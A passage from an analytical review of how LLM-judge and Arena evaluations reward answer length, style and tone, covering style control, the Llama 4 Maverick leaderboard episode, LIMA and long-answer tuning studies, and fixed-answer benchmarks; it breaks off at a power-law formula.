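If a model's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its opponents', style control lowers its score by about 43 points. If only half of the length weight is bias, the model deserved 21 or 22 of those points, so the reduction is too large. Points gained from traits the features miss, such as a confident tone or flattery, stay in the score and inflate it. *What Wins a Vote?* therefore warns that a style-controlled score "should not be read as pure skill".

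The regression also fits a single set of preferences to all voters. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for 115 people who had each taken part in at least 25 Arena battles. They found an average correlation of only 0.04 between a person's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one, and concluded that people's preferences differ fundamentally. But these individual rankings cover up to 20 models and often rest on a few dozen votes, so chance alone would make many of them differ from the overall ranking. The chess-style Elo method gave an average correlation of 0.43 on the same votes, and such a large gap between the two methods suggests that there are too few votes per person to rank models for individuals.

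A randomised trial would settle much of this. The site could restyle answers at random before showing them, for instance by stripping the markdown from half of them or shortening some without losing content, and compare the votes. LMSYS wrote in August 2024 that it was looking forward to running such trials. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists no such trial. The closest experiments are still small ones in which researchers edited answers and asked a few people to choose.

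### Style control in 2026

Style control began as an optional view and is now the standard one for text. *RSI Arena* dates the change to May 2025, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of the site's Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena has published the code for its leaderboards, including the style-controlled ones.

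Arena does not apply this default to every ranking. In August 2025 it switched its ranking of models with web search to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because response style had different effects there than in general chat. Length had no clear effect on the SciArena votes. A length weight from general chat may therefore be wrong for other kinds of questions.

Arena has since adjusted for other biases in the same way. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles between two models. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Older and newer scores therefore do not come from exactly the same regression, even when both are labeled "style control".

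### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a model that Meta had tuned for voters took second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta announced the score of 1417 as Llama 4 Maverick's, but Simon Willison noticed in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the announcement attributed it to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one Meta had released.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and changing its policies. It wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and the site had no specific rule against customised models.

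With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, The Decoder reported. The released version later appeared in 32nd place, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If the two versions had differed only in length and markdown, style control should have brought them to roughly the same level, but a large gap remained. The rest of the gap could come from tone, since Chen and colleagues found that controlling for it lowered the experimental version further, or from other habits that please voters, or from better answers. Separating these causes would require comparing the two versions on questions with known answers.

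The case is a reason for caution about style-controlled scores for any tuned model, because four counts can cover only a small part of what tuning changes. It can't be cited as an example of small-data tuning, because neither Meta nor LMArena indicated in their statements how many examples were used to tune the chat version.

### What the votes imply for thousand-example models

These leaderboards mostly rank large models from companies. All 13 models in Scale AI's first ranking come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* counts 40.9% of the models on its leaderboard in April 2025 as open, but these include families such as Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google develop with far more resources than the groups behind the small-data papers had. No LIMA, Guanaco or Instruct-SkillMix model appears in LMSYS's 2024 tables of rank changes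 or among the models that Arena has added since July 2025. The votes show how strongly people respond to style, but they provide very little direct evidence about models tuned on a thousand examples.

Arena's results can still give a rough idea of how much of LIMA's lead over Alpaca length might explain. Crowd workers preferred LIMA in 67% of comparisons, excluding ties. If those workers had responded to length as Arena's voters do, and LIMA's answers had been one standard deviation longer on average, LIMA would have won 61% of comparisons at equal length. With a difference of two standard deviations, it would have won 55%, and the lead would disappear only with a difference of nearly three.

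LIMA's data seems to produce much longer answers than Alpaca's. The average lengths Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured with Llama-2-7B give a fraction of 0.40 before standardising. The crowd workers may also have cared more about length than Arena's voters do. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study gave a correct 100-word answer an expected score of 67% against a correct 50-word one, which is as large as LIMA's whole lead over Alpaca, although part of that preference was for useful detail. Judging by Arena's weight, some of LIMA's lead would probably survive at equal length, but Wu and Aji's result makes it possible that none would.

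## Tuning on long answers and comparing outputs at equal length

Correcting for length by regression is unreliable when one model always writes more than the other, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. A more direct approach is to have both models write answers of similar length and have a judge compare them. Models tuned on long answers are a good test case because they tend to write long answers, which judges often prefer.

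### Long training answers and high win rates

In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned LLaMA-13B on 12 instruction sets and two mixtures of them. They tested the models on fixed-answer benchmarks and on the first version of AlpacaEval. The table shows six of the sets. Flan V2 and CoT consist of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions, and CoT adds worked reasoning. GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's prompts with answers from GPT-4, and ShareGPT contains users' conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants.

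| Training set | Average training answer, in tokens | MMLU | School maths | Coding | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2% |
| CoT | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0% |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1% |
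| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5% |

The Flan V2 and ShareGPT models are about one point apart on MMLU but 67 points apart on AlpacaEval. Across the 13B models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. This measure counts each distinct token once, so repetition doesn't raise it. Only three of the 12 instruction sets have answers that average more than 100 tokens, and only the models tuned on those three won more than 22% of their comparisons.

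This correlation does not establish that GPT-4 rewards length for its own sake, because the training sets with long answers differ from the others in many ways. Their answers mostly come from capable assistants, while Flan V2's are often just a few words, which is a poor reply to someone who wants a letter or a travel plan. The ShareGPT model was also better than the Flan V2 model at maths and twice as good at coding. Even though GPT4-Alpaca and Alpaca share the same prompts, GPT-4's answers are two and a half times as long and probably better. Any trait that increases with the number of unique tokens could produce the same correlation. Wang and colleagues do not think GPT-4 merely counts tokens, but they warn that its preferences may hide differences in capability.

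Their human ratings support that warning. Eighteen researchers and students marked an answer as acceptable only if it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. A 65B model tuned on human-written data gave acceptable answers more often than a 7B model whose training data included GPT-written answers. But the 7B model scored higher on AlpacaEval, 48.6% to 43.4%.

### The thousand longest answers

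All of these training sets are too large to count as small data. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a thousand examples chosen by length alone would be enough. They tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared the result with the same base model tuned on LIMA's data, on all of Alpaca, and on AlpaGasus-1k, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded highest. Few of the longest examples were also in AlpaGasus-1k, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of the longest answers 3.5 out of 5.

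GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets, with each pair presented in both orders. The model tuned on the longest answers beat the LIMA-tuned model on 46.3% of prompts, lost on 28.3% and tied on the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 59%. Google's PaLM-2 also preferred the model tuned on the longest answers when used as the judge.

On these prompts, the LIMA-tuned model and the model tuned on the longest Alpaca examples gave answers of similar length, although LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Alpaca-tuned model's answers were about a third longer than the LIMA-tuned model's. Training on longer examples therefore doesn't always make a model write more.

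Results with other base models are better evidence that GPT-4 doesn't automatically prefer the model that writes longer answers. With Mistral-7B, the model tuned on LIMA wrote more (1,197 characters on AlpacaEval against 937), but GPT-4 preferred the one tuned on Alpaca's longest answers. With Llama-2-13B, both models averaged about 1,100 characters, and GPT-4 preferred the one tuned on LIMA. The claim that Alpaca's longest answers make a better training set than LIMA therefore holds for two of the three base models.

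Answers of equal length can differ in how much information they contain. Asked for a five-day trip through Switzerland, the LIMA-tuned Llama-2-7B listed the same restaurants and bars several times a day and ran out of space before the fifth day. The model tuned on Alpaca's longest answers wrote a complete plan, though it recommended a cheese that doesn't exist. A judge would have good reason to prefer the complete plan. Zhao and colleagues published only ten such examples, too few to show how often the LIMA-tuned model's answers were long because of repetition.

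### Longest against random

A fairer test of selection by length compares the thousand longest examples with a thousand random ones from the same source. Zhao and colleagues did this for Alpaca, for Evol-Instruct (70,000 examples of varying difficulty) and for OpenHermes, a mixed collection of about a million examples. PaLM-2 judged the direct comparisons, and GPT-4 graded MT-Bench.

| Source | Longest wins | Ties | Longest loses | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, longest |
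|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.7% | 29.1% | 31.2% | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| OpenHermes | 84.3% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 4.06 | 4.18 |

Tuning on the thousand longest answers wins by a wide margin on Alpaca and OpenHermes, but its lead on MT-Bench is at most a quarter of a point. This may be because PaLM-2 is more sensitive to length than GPT-4, or because extra detail is more noticeable when two answers are side by side. The small lead on Evol-Instruct fits a length effect, because Evol-Instruct's ordinary answers seem to be longer than Alpaca's. On AlpacaEval, answers from a model tuned on all of Evol-Instruct averaged 850 characters, against 586 for one tuned on all of Alpaca.

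The model tuned on 1,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples also scored 3.74 on MT-Bench, the same as the model tuned on all 52,000, so on that test 1,000 examples were enough to match the full set, even without selection.

On MT-Bench, too, models tuned on Alpaca's longest answers do not consistently outscore models tuned on LIMA's data. With Llama-2-7B, the long-answer model scored 3.96 and the LIMA model scored 3.95. The scores were 5.32 and 5.18 with Llama-2-13B, and 5.80 and 6.18 with Mistral-7B.

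### Two tests at equal length

The models tuned on all of Alpaca and on AlpaGasus-1k wrote much shorter answers than the one tuned on the longest examples. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways to remove this difference in length.

A language model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-answer token. For the two short-answer versions of Llama-2-7B, the researchers blocked that token until each had written 150 tokens. This brought the average lengths close together, but both GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still clearly preferred the model tuned on the longest answers.

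Blocking the token can damage an answer, which weakens this test. A model that has answered a question fully in 40 tokens has to produce 110 more, and it may repeat itself, contradict what it wrote or drift to another subject. Its opponent can stop when it has finished. The result shows that judges don't reward forced padding, which agrees with how well GPT-4 resisted repeated lists in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. But it doesn't show how the short-answer models would do if they could write good 150-token answers.

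The other test controlled length with prompts, which should do less damage. Zhao and colleagues switched to Mistral-7B because none of the prompts they tried worked on Llama-2-7B. Asking for a certain number of paragraphs raised the Alpaca model's average to 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model tuned on the longest answers. For the comparison with AlpaGasus-1k, they also asked the long-answer model to use as few words as possible. The averages were then 143 tokens for AlpaGasus-1k and 158 for the long-answer model. Both judges again preferred the long-answer model.

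This is the paper's best evidence that the preference depends on more than length. In the comparison with the full Alpaca model, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average. But the researchers matched only average lengths, so the two answers in many individual comparisons may still have differed in length. An unusual request for several paragraphs may also be harder for a model that has mostly seen short answers, so part of its loss may come from the prompt.

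### What the human raters compared

Zhao and colleagues also collected 425 human preferences on 100 prompts, comparing the model tuned on Alpaca's longest answers with the one tuned on all of Alpaca. They told the raters to judge only relevance and helpfulness and to ignore length and an engaging tone. The model tuned on the longest answers had a win rate of 71.0%. Votes on the same prompt are not independent, but even with only one independent verdict per prompt, the margin of error would be about nine points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

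People told to ignore length may still let it affect their ratings, just as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did not judge criteria separately when told to. The raters also had a legitimate reason to prefer the fuller answers, because short answers often leave out something useful. On AlpacaEval, the full Alpaca model's answers are only a third as long as its opponent's.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the full Alpaca model differently from the small-data models, so some of the 71% could come from the training settings. They trained the full model for three passes over the data and cut every example at 512 tokens, but trained the small-data models for 15 passes at a lower learning rate, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The comparison with LIMA used the same settings for both models but had no human raters.

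### Rewriting the answers at the same length

The next table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and average lengths in characters. All the models share the base model Llama-2-7B.

| Training data | Win rate | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 2.74% | 586 |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 2.69% | 745 |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00% | 1,732 |
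| The same, with NEFTune | 7.88% | 1,801 |
| The same, with NEFTune and a higher output limit | 7.83% | 2,478 |

The first four scores are too close to rank, because with 805 prompts each has a standard error of about 0.6 points. LIMA's longer answers did no better than the full Alpaca model's, so writing more is not enough to raise a score. But all four models lose to GPT-4 Turbo almost every time, so the test may be too hard to reveal a moderate difference between them.

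The rewritten data brought a much larger gain. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise each of the 1,000 longest answers and then write a better one with the same content. Tuning on the new answers nearly doubled the win rate, from 3.16% to 6.00%, while the tuned model's answers became slightly shorter. Llama-2-Chat-7B, Meta's assistant built on the same base model, scored 4.96% after training with about three million preference comparisons.

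Length cannot explain that gain, but the style of the answers could. Zhao and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the level of detail and the structure of each answer, and suggested adding bullet points and using "comprehensive words". Model judges favour these traits in the editing experiments. The prompt also mentions accuracy and relevance, so the rewriting may have corrected errors and removed confusing passages. Because Zhao and colleagues changed all of this together, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

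Rewriting examples also seems to matter more than selecting them. In an earlier project, other researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Llama-2-7B tuned on that set scored 5.93%, with answers averaging 1,470 characters. The model tuned on the thousand rewritten examples did equally well with a fiftieth of the data. That supports the small-data claim, at least on this test, but it also means that the high score came from rewriting the thousand examples, not from choosing the longest ones.

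NEFTune adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the text during training. It raised the score by another 1.88 points with Llama-2-7B without changing answer length much, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points with the other two base models.

The last row of the table gives the result of another length test. Zhao and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average length rose by more than a third but the win rate stayed the same, so they conclude that length alone has little influence. But a higher limit only affects answers that had reached the old one. An answer of 2,048 tokens is several pages long, and a 7B model that is still writing at that point has probably failed to stop. At about four characters per token, about 70 such answers out of 805 would account for the entire increase. These answers would win few comparisons at either length,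 even if the judge favors longer answers in ordinary cases.

More convincingly, after an early stage of training, the answers of the model tuned on rewritten data became shorter with further passes over the data, while its win rate kept rising.

### Do the benchmark gains settle it?

Zhao and colleagues call their analyses "conclusive evidence" that the judges' length bias does not explain their results. The analyses include scores on four multiple-choice tests, which judges' preferences cannot affect: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The researchers left out HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, because some of its questions use the same wikiHow articles as LIMA's training set.

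| Llama-2-7B | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.0 | 46.6 | 39.0 | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| Tuned on all of Alpaca | 53.9 | 47.1 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 53.3 |
| Tuned on the rewritten thousand | 56.7 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 72.5 | 56.4 |

Tuning on the thousand rewritten examples raised the average benchmark score by 3.3 points, so it did more than make answers more appealing to a judge. But TruthfulQA accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, and MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, hardly changed. With Llama-2-13B, too, TruthfulQA rose by 4.8 points and MMLU by only 0.2. Tuning may have taught the models to prefer careful statements over popular myths, which is useful but narrower than the improvement the preference results suggest.

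The benchmarks also rank the models differently than the judges do. LIMA averaged 55.9, while the model tuned on Alpaca's longest answers in their original form scored only about a point above the base model. On the same base model, GPT-4 preferred the longest-answer model to LIMA by 46.3% to 28.3%. Both measures could be right, since a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a travel plan is complete, but the benchmark scores don't support GPT-4's preference.

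Zhao and colleagues also tested the models without a model judge, by measuring how much their summaries of long documents overlapped with human-written ones. All the tuned models did far better than the base model. The model tuned on the longest answers scored 14.8, 15.3 and 17.1 on three tests, and AlpaGasus-1k scored 15.2, 15.0 and 17.0. Tuning on long answers therefore didn't harm performance on a task that calls for brevity, but it had no clear advantage over tuning on data chosen by a grader.

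The evidence rules out the simplest explanation, that judges just picked the longer answer. But judges may still have preferred detail, structure and tone, which a model can learn along with length and keep when it writes less. The evidence is therefore not conclusive for the wider claim that the models are better.

### When the judge prefers detail

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar experiment and looked at why GPT-4 chose the winners. He took the longest answers from Alpaca, from Dolly (15,000 examples written by people) and from WizardLM's 70,000 examples, and tuned Llama-2-7B with the same settings throughout. This avoids the differing training settings that complicate Zhao and colleagues' comparison with the full Alpaca set.

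A model tuned on the thousand longest Alpaca examples had a winning score of 1.45 against a model tuned on all of Alpaca, where 1 means equal wins and losses. It scored 1.46 against a model tuned on a random thousand. The longest thousand from Dolly scored 1.14 against the full set. The longest thousand from WizardLM did worse than the full set, and it took 4,200 examples to reach 1.19, so a thousand long examples are not always enough.

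Shen then inspected 50 of the comparisons that the model tuned on Alpaca's thousand longest answers won against the full-data model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4's stated reason for preferring the winner was its greater detail. A human annotator agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In another four, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because of its detail. Shen takes this 8% error rate as a sign that GPT-4's verdicts are reliable enough.

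The 50 cases come from a test set of 252 prompts on which the model won 151 times, tied 36 times and lost 65 times. If the sample is typical, about 100 of the wins depended on extra detail in otherwise equal answers, and 12 were mistakes. Counting those 100 as ties and the mistakes as losses leaves 39 wins, 136 ties and 77 losses, which turns the model's large lead into a deficit. This is only a rough calculation, because Shen didn't inspect the losses, some of which might also be mistakes. But it shows that the result depends mostly on whether the extra detail deserves credit.

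The annotator thought the detail was valuable, and in many cases that is probably right. Someone asking how to prepare for an interview will usually want more than one tip. But the annotator read GPT-4's explanations during the inspection, which could have made the detail seem more valuable, and there was no second annotator to compare with. With only 50 cases, the share of mistakes could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

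As a further check, Shen removed "level of details" from GPT-4's criteria and told it not to let length influence its verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict as before 94.17% of the time. Shen concludes that the original prompt had not biased the evaluation. But a judge that can't follow such an instruction would also give the same verdicts. A similar warning had almost no effect on the length-biased judges that Hou and colleagues tested.

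The results on tests with fixed answers are more reassuring. Tuning on all of Alpaca lowered the base model's average across seven tests from 47.4 to 46.2, while tuning on a random thousand examples raised it to 47.9 and tuning on the thousand with the longest answers raised it to 49.9. The longest thousand again brought no real gain on MMLU (45.70, against 45.65 for the base model). This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results, in which selecting long answers modestly improved scores on some tests but did not add general knowledge.

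### How few answers can change a score

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, used as few as ten examples to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. They took the 50 questions, out of 142, whose answers GPT-4o had scored highest, and had GPT-4o rewrite those answers to add features such as verbosity or an appeal to authority. They kept a rewritten answer only if it still scored at least 9 out of 10. They then tuned the model on either the clean answers or the biased rewrites and tested it on the other 92 questions. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, an open model trained as a judge, scored its answers from 1 to 10.

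| Tuning data | GPT-4o | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,050 Alpaca examples | 8.73 | 7.78 |

Tuning on ten clean answers raised the score GPT-4o gave the model by 0.79 points, and adding 40 more had almost no further effect. Ten examples can hardly teach a model the facts it needs to answer 92 other questions, so they must mainly have changed how it answers. That change may still be a real improvement, for example if the model became more direct. A preference for length is unlikely to explain the higher score, because GPT-4o also gave a high score to a model tuned on Alpaca, whose answers are short.

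The two judges disagreed on which tuning improved the model. GPT-4o rated the models tuned on clean answers higher, but JudgeLM favored the ones tuned on biased answers at every size Gao and colleagues tried. JudgeLM also rated the Alpaca-tuned model below the original, while GPT-4o rated it well above. On harder exam questions, however, both judges scored the model tuned on 50 clean answers above the one tuned on 50 biased answers.

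The study cannot show what ten examples would do for a base model, which still has to learn to act as an assistant. Some of the differences between rows are also small for a test of 92 questions. Still, if ten answers selected for a judge's approval can change that judge's scores this much, a thousand answers chosen or rewritten by a similar model could raise a win rate without making the tuned model more capable.

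### Length as a way to choose training data

Researchers now often use the longest examples as a baseline when testing a new selection method. One proposed explanation for the success of these examples is that long answers contain more to learn. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of an Alpaca text and the number of features it activated. This is weak support, since almost any longer text will cover more things. The paper also finds that the longest examples are not always the best choice.

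*ProDS* (2025) tested length more directly. It selected 5% of Alpaca, then built a second 5% set with the same mix of topics and the longest answers available. Tuning on the second set hardly changed the model's performance. On the test set, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than the ones it rejected, so a model tuned on long answers had no preference for length to benefit from.

Other recent studies check for length effects without fully removing them. *MADS* (2026) compares its selected examples with a random set of the same length distribution. The selected set improved results by 5.10% on average and the matched random set by 2.28%. But the matching applies to the instructions, and a model learns how much to write from the answers. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method chose answers averaging 193 tokens, while IFD, a popular method,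 chose answers averaging 317. The paper argues that its gains are therefore unlikely to come from longer outputs. That is plausible, but LIMA's example shows that the length of training answers does not reliably predict the length of a model's own answers.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that IFD beat another selection method, DEITA, on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks with known answers. IFD's tendency to select long answers may help explain this result, but the two papers used different data, so the connection is only a guess.

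Random selection is a surprisingly strong baseline. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million and found that many recent methods did worse than picking at random. One method, which compares a model's internal representations of the examples, did consistently well. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tested sets closer in size to LIMA's, with 500 to 10,000 examples chosen to suit a particular task. The algorithm that did best on small sets generally lost its advantage as the sets grew, and no algorithm showed a consistent pattern when the examples came from a different pool.

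However, random subsets do not always match the full data. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, models tuned on a random 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the official Alpaca model. Zhao and colleagues found no difference between a random subset and the full data on MT-Bench, and in Shen's study, tuning on a random thousand examples gave better results on fixed-answer tests than tuning on the full set. The studies differ in base model, judge and training settings, so the disagreement may have little to do with the data.

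Training sets with the same number of examples can also differ in how much text they contain. *DeGMatch* (2026) reports that the 10,000 longest examples in its pool of maths problems contain 142.3 million tokens, against 60.3 million for a random 10,000. A model tuned on the longest examples therefore gets more than twice as much training text, and may do better for that reason alone. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) instead fixes the total number of tokens and recommends penalising length. It divides each example's estimated value by its length raised to a power, usually 1.6, so an example twice as long needs about three times the estimated value to rank equally.

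Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA but only about five times as much answer text, because its answers average 65 tokens and LIMA's about 685. Zhao and colleagues also trained on LIMA's data for 15 passes and on Alpaca's for three, so both models processed roughly ten million answer tokens, ignoring any text cut at the length limits. The two models scored equally on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is still a success for LIMA because it contains far less distinct material. But a thousand examples of LIMA's length take much more work to write than a thousand of Alpaca's, so using the smaller set reduces the writing work by less than the number of examples suggests.

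## Tests with known right answers

Detail, structure and tone can sway a judge even when two answers are the same length, but they don't affect the score when a program checks the final answer against an answer key. Fixed-answer benchmarks can therefore show whether small-data tuning improves anything besides presentation. Zhao and colleagues used them as a secondary check on models tuned on long answers and found modest gains. Several other groups have used them as the main test.

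### LIMA's examples on 34 benchmarks

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model tuned on a thousand examples could score well both with a judge and on tests with known right answers. They tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML, on LIMA's examples or on MosaicML's instruction sets, Instruct-v1 and Instruct-v3. Instruct-v1 has 59,300 examples, mostly short answers to questions and everyday requests. Instruct-v3 has 56,200 and adds maths problems, database queries and many questions about long passages. MosaicML designed both sets partly to raise benchmark scores. The researchers also tuned the 7B model on 5,000 random examples from Instruct-v1 and the 30B model on 1,000 from Instruct-v3.

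They scored the models on 34 benchmarks in five categories: world knowledge (including MMLU), commonsense reasoning, language understanding, symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic, and reading comprehension. The scoring subtracts the accuracy expected from random guessing, then rescales the result so that a perfect score is 1. On a four-option test, 30% correct becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

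For the judged comparison, each model answered LIMA's 300 test prompts three times. GPT-4 chose between two models' answers and could not call a tie. The table multiplies benchmark scores by 100, and its last column gives the share of verdicts in which GPT-4 chose each model over the LIMA-tuned model of the same size.

| Model and tuning data | All five categories | Reading comprehension | Average of the other four | Preferred to the LIMA model |
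|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 33.3 | 38.0 | 32.2 | – |
| 7B, LIMA | 34.1 | 37.2 | 33.4 | – |
| 7B, 5,000 Instruct | 35.6 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 40.9% |
| 7B, all Instruct | 36.0 | 43.4 | 34.2 | 45.3% |
| 7B, 5,000 Instruct and LIMA | 34.9 | 40.7 | 33.5 | 65.1% |
| 30B, none | 42.9 | 48.4 | 41.5 | – |
| 30B, LIMA | 43.9 | 45.6 | 43.5 | – |
| 30B, 1,000 Instruct | 46.6 | 58.2 | 43.8 | 20.5% |
| 30B, all Instruct | 46.1 | 60.2 | 42.6 | 39.3% |
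| 30B, 1,000 Instruct and LIMA | 45.2 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 46.7% |

GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned models to every model tuned only on Instruct data, but the Instruct-tuned models all scored higher on the benchmarks. The 7B comparison with the full Instruct set is the least certain, because 45.3% is within two standard errors of an even split.

Small random subsets did about as well on the benchmarks as the full sets, so the claim that a small dataset can suffice does not depend on a judge. For the 30B model, 1,000 examples were enough. Mixing Instruct and LIMA data gave benchmark scores between those of the two sets used separately. With GPT-4 as the judge, the mix did much better than Instruct data alone, and at 7B it also beat LIMA data alone.

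Small differences in the table mean little because Jha and colleagues tuned each model only once. They also report two scores for the same untuned 7B model, 33.3 and 32.4. That 0.9 gap is larger than the LIMA-tuned 7B model's 0.8 lead over its base model.

### What the reading tests reward

Most of the gap between the LIMA-tuned models and those tuned on all of Instruct comes from reading comprehension. At 30B, the LIMA-tuned model is 14.6 points behind in that category and slightly ahead on the average of the other four. At 7B, reading comprehension accounts for about two thirds of the LIMA-tuned model's deficit.

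Instruct-v3 contains many reading exercises, so training on it may have improved the 30B model's reading comprehension. But the scores also depend on the form of the answer. Short-answer tests count a response as correct only if it begins with the right answer or a listed alternative. Many of LIMA's training answers begin by acknowledging the question, and a model that does the same would be marked wrong even if it understood the passage. The LIMA-tuned 30B model even scores below its base model on reading. Training on a thousand good answers is unlikely to have damaged its comprehension, so the form of its answers is a more plausible cause.

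The benchmark results therefore do not show that training on LIMA's examples leaves a model with less knowledge than training on Instruct's, or that GPT-4's preference was sound. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-tuned models' answers tended to be longer and to use bullet points, but they did not compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

Jha and colleagues repeated the judged comparison on 300 test prompts from Instruct-v3. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA-tuned models to those tuned on Instruct data. At 30B, it chose the LIMA-tuned model over the mixed one 66.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% on LIMA's own prompts. The mixed model had trained on a thousand examples of the same tasks as the new prompts, so it should have done better on them if GPT-4 had mainly rewarded correct answers. Many of these prompts have right answers, but the paper does not report whether the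 preferred responses were correct.

### When a judge prefers wrong answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured both preference and accuracy on the same questions. They tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SubQA, whose questions require two facts in sequence, such as which government post a certain film's leading actress later held. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

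| Task | LIMA model: accuracy | Task-tuned model: accuracy | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model | GPT-4o prefers task-tuned model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The task-tuned model answered 46.5% of the maths problems correctly and the LIMA-tuned model 14.7%, yet GPT-4o almost never preferred the task-tuned model's answers. The task-tuned model must have been right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems (46.5 − 14.7). GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer on all but 15.6% of the problems, so it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2% (31.8 − 15.6).

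That calculation assumes both models were scored fairly. The task-tuned model had learned to end its answers with a special marker followed by the final number, and a scoring program that looks for the marker could miss correct answers from the LIMA-tuned model. But the LIMA-tuned model's true accuracy would have to be about 31%, twice the reported figure, for the lower limit to fall to zero.

The task-tuned answers are also unappealing to read because they consist of short sub-questions and calculations, some of which repeat the same expression. A student might reasonably prefer a fuller explanation if both answers were correct, but a clear explanation of a wrong result is much less useful.

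GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model on the two-step questions, so preference and accuracy do not always conflict, but that test has only 100 questions. Both results come from one base model and one judge. Even so, the maths result is the most direct evidence here that training on LIMA's examples can produce wrong answers that a judge prefers for their presentation.

### How accuracy grows with more examples

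Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned base models on sets of increasing size. They fitted the results with a power law, in which P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that differ between tasks and models:

P = a × D^(1/b)

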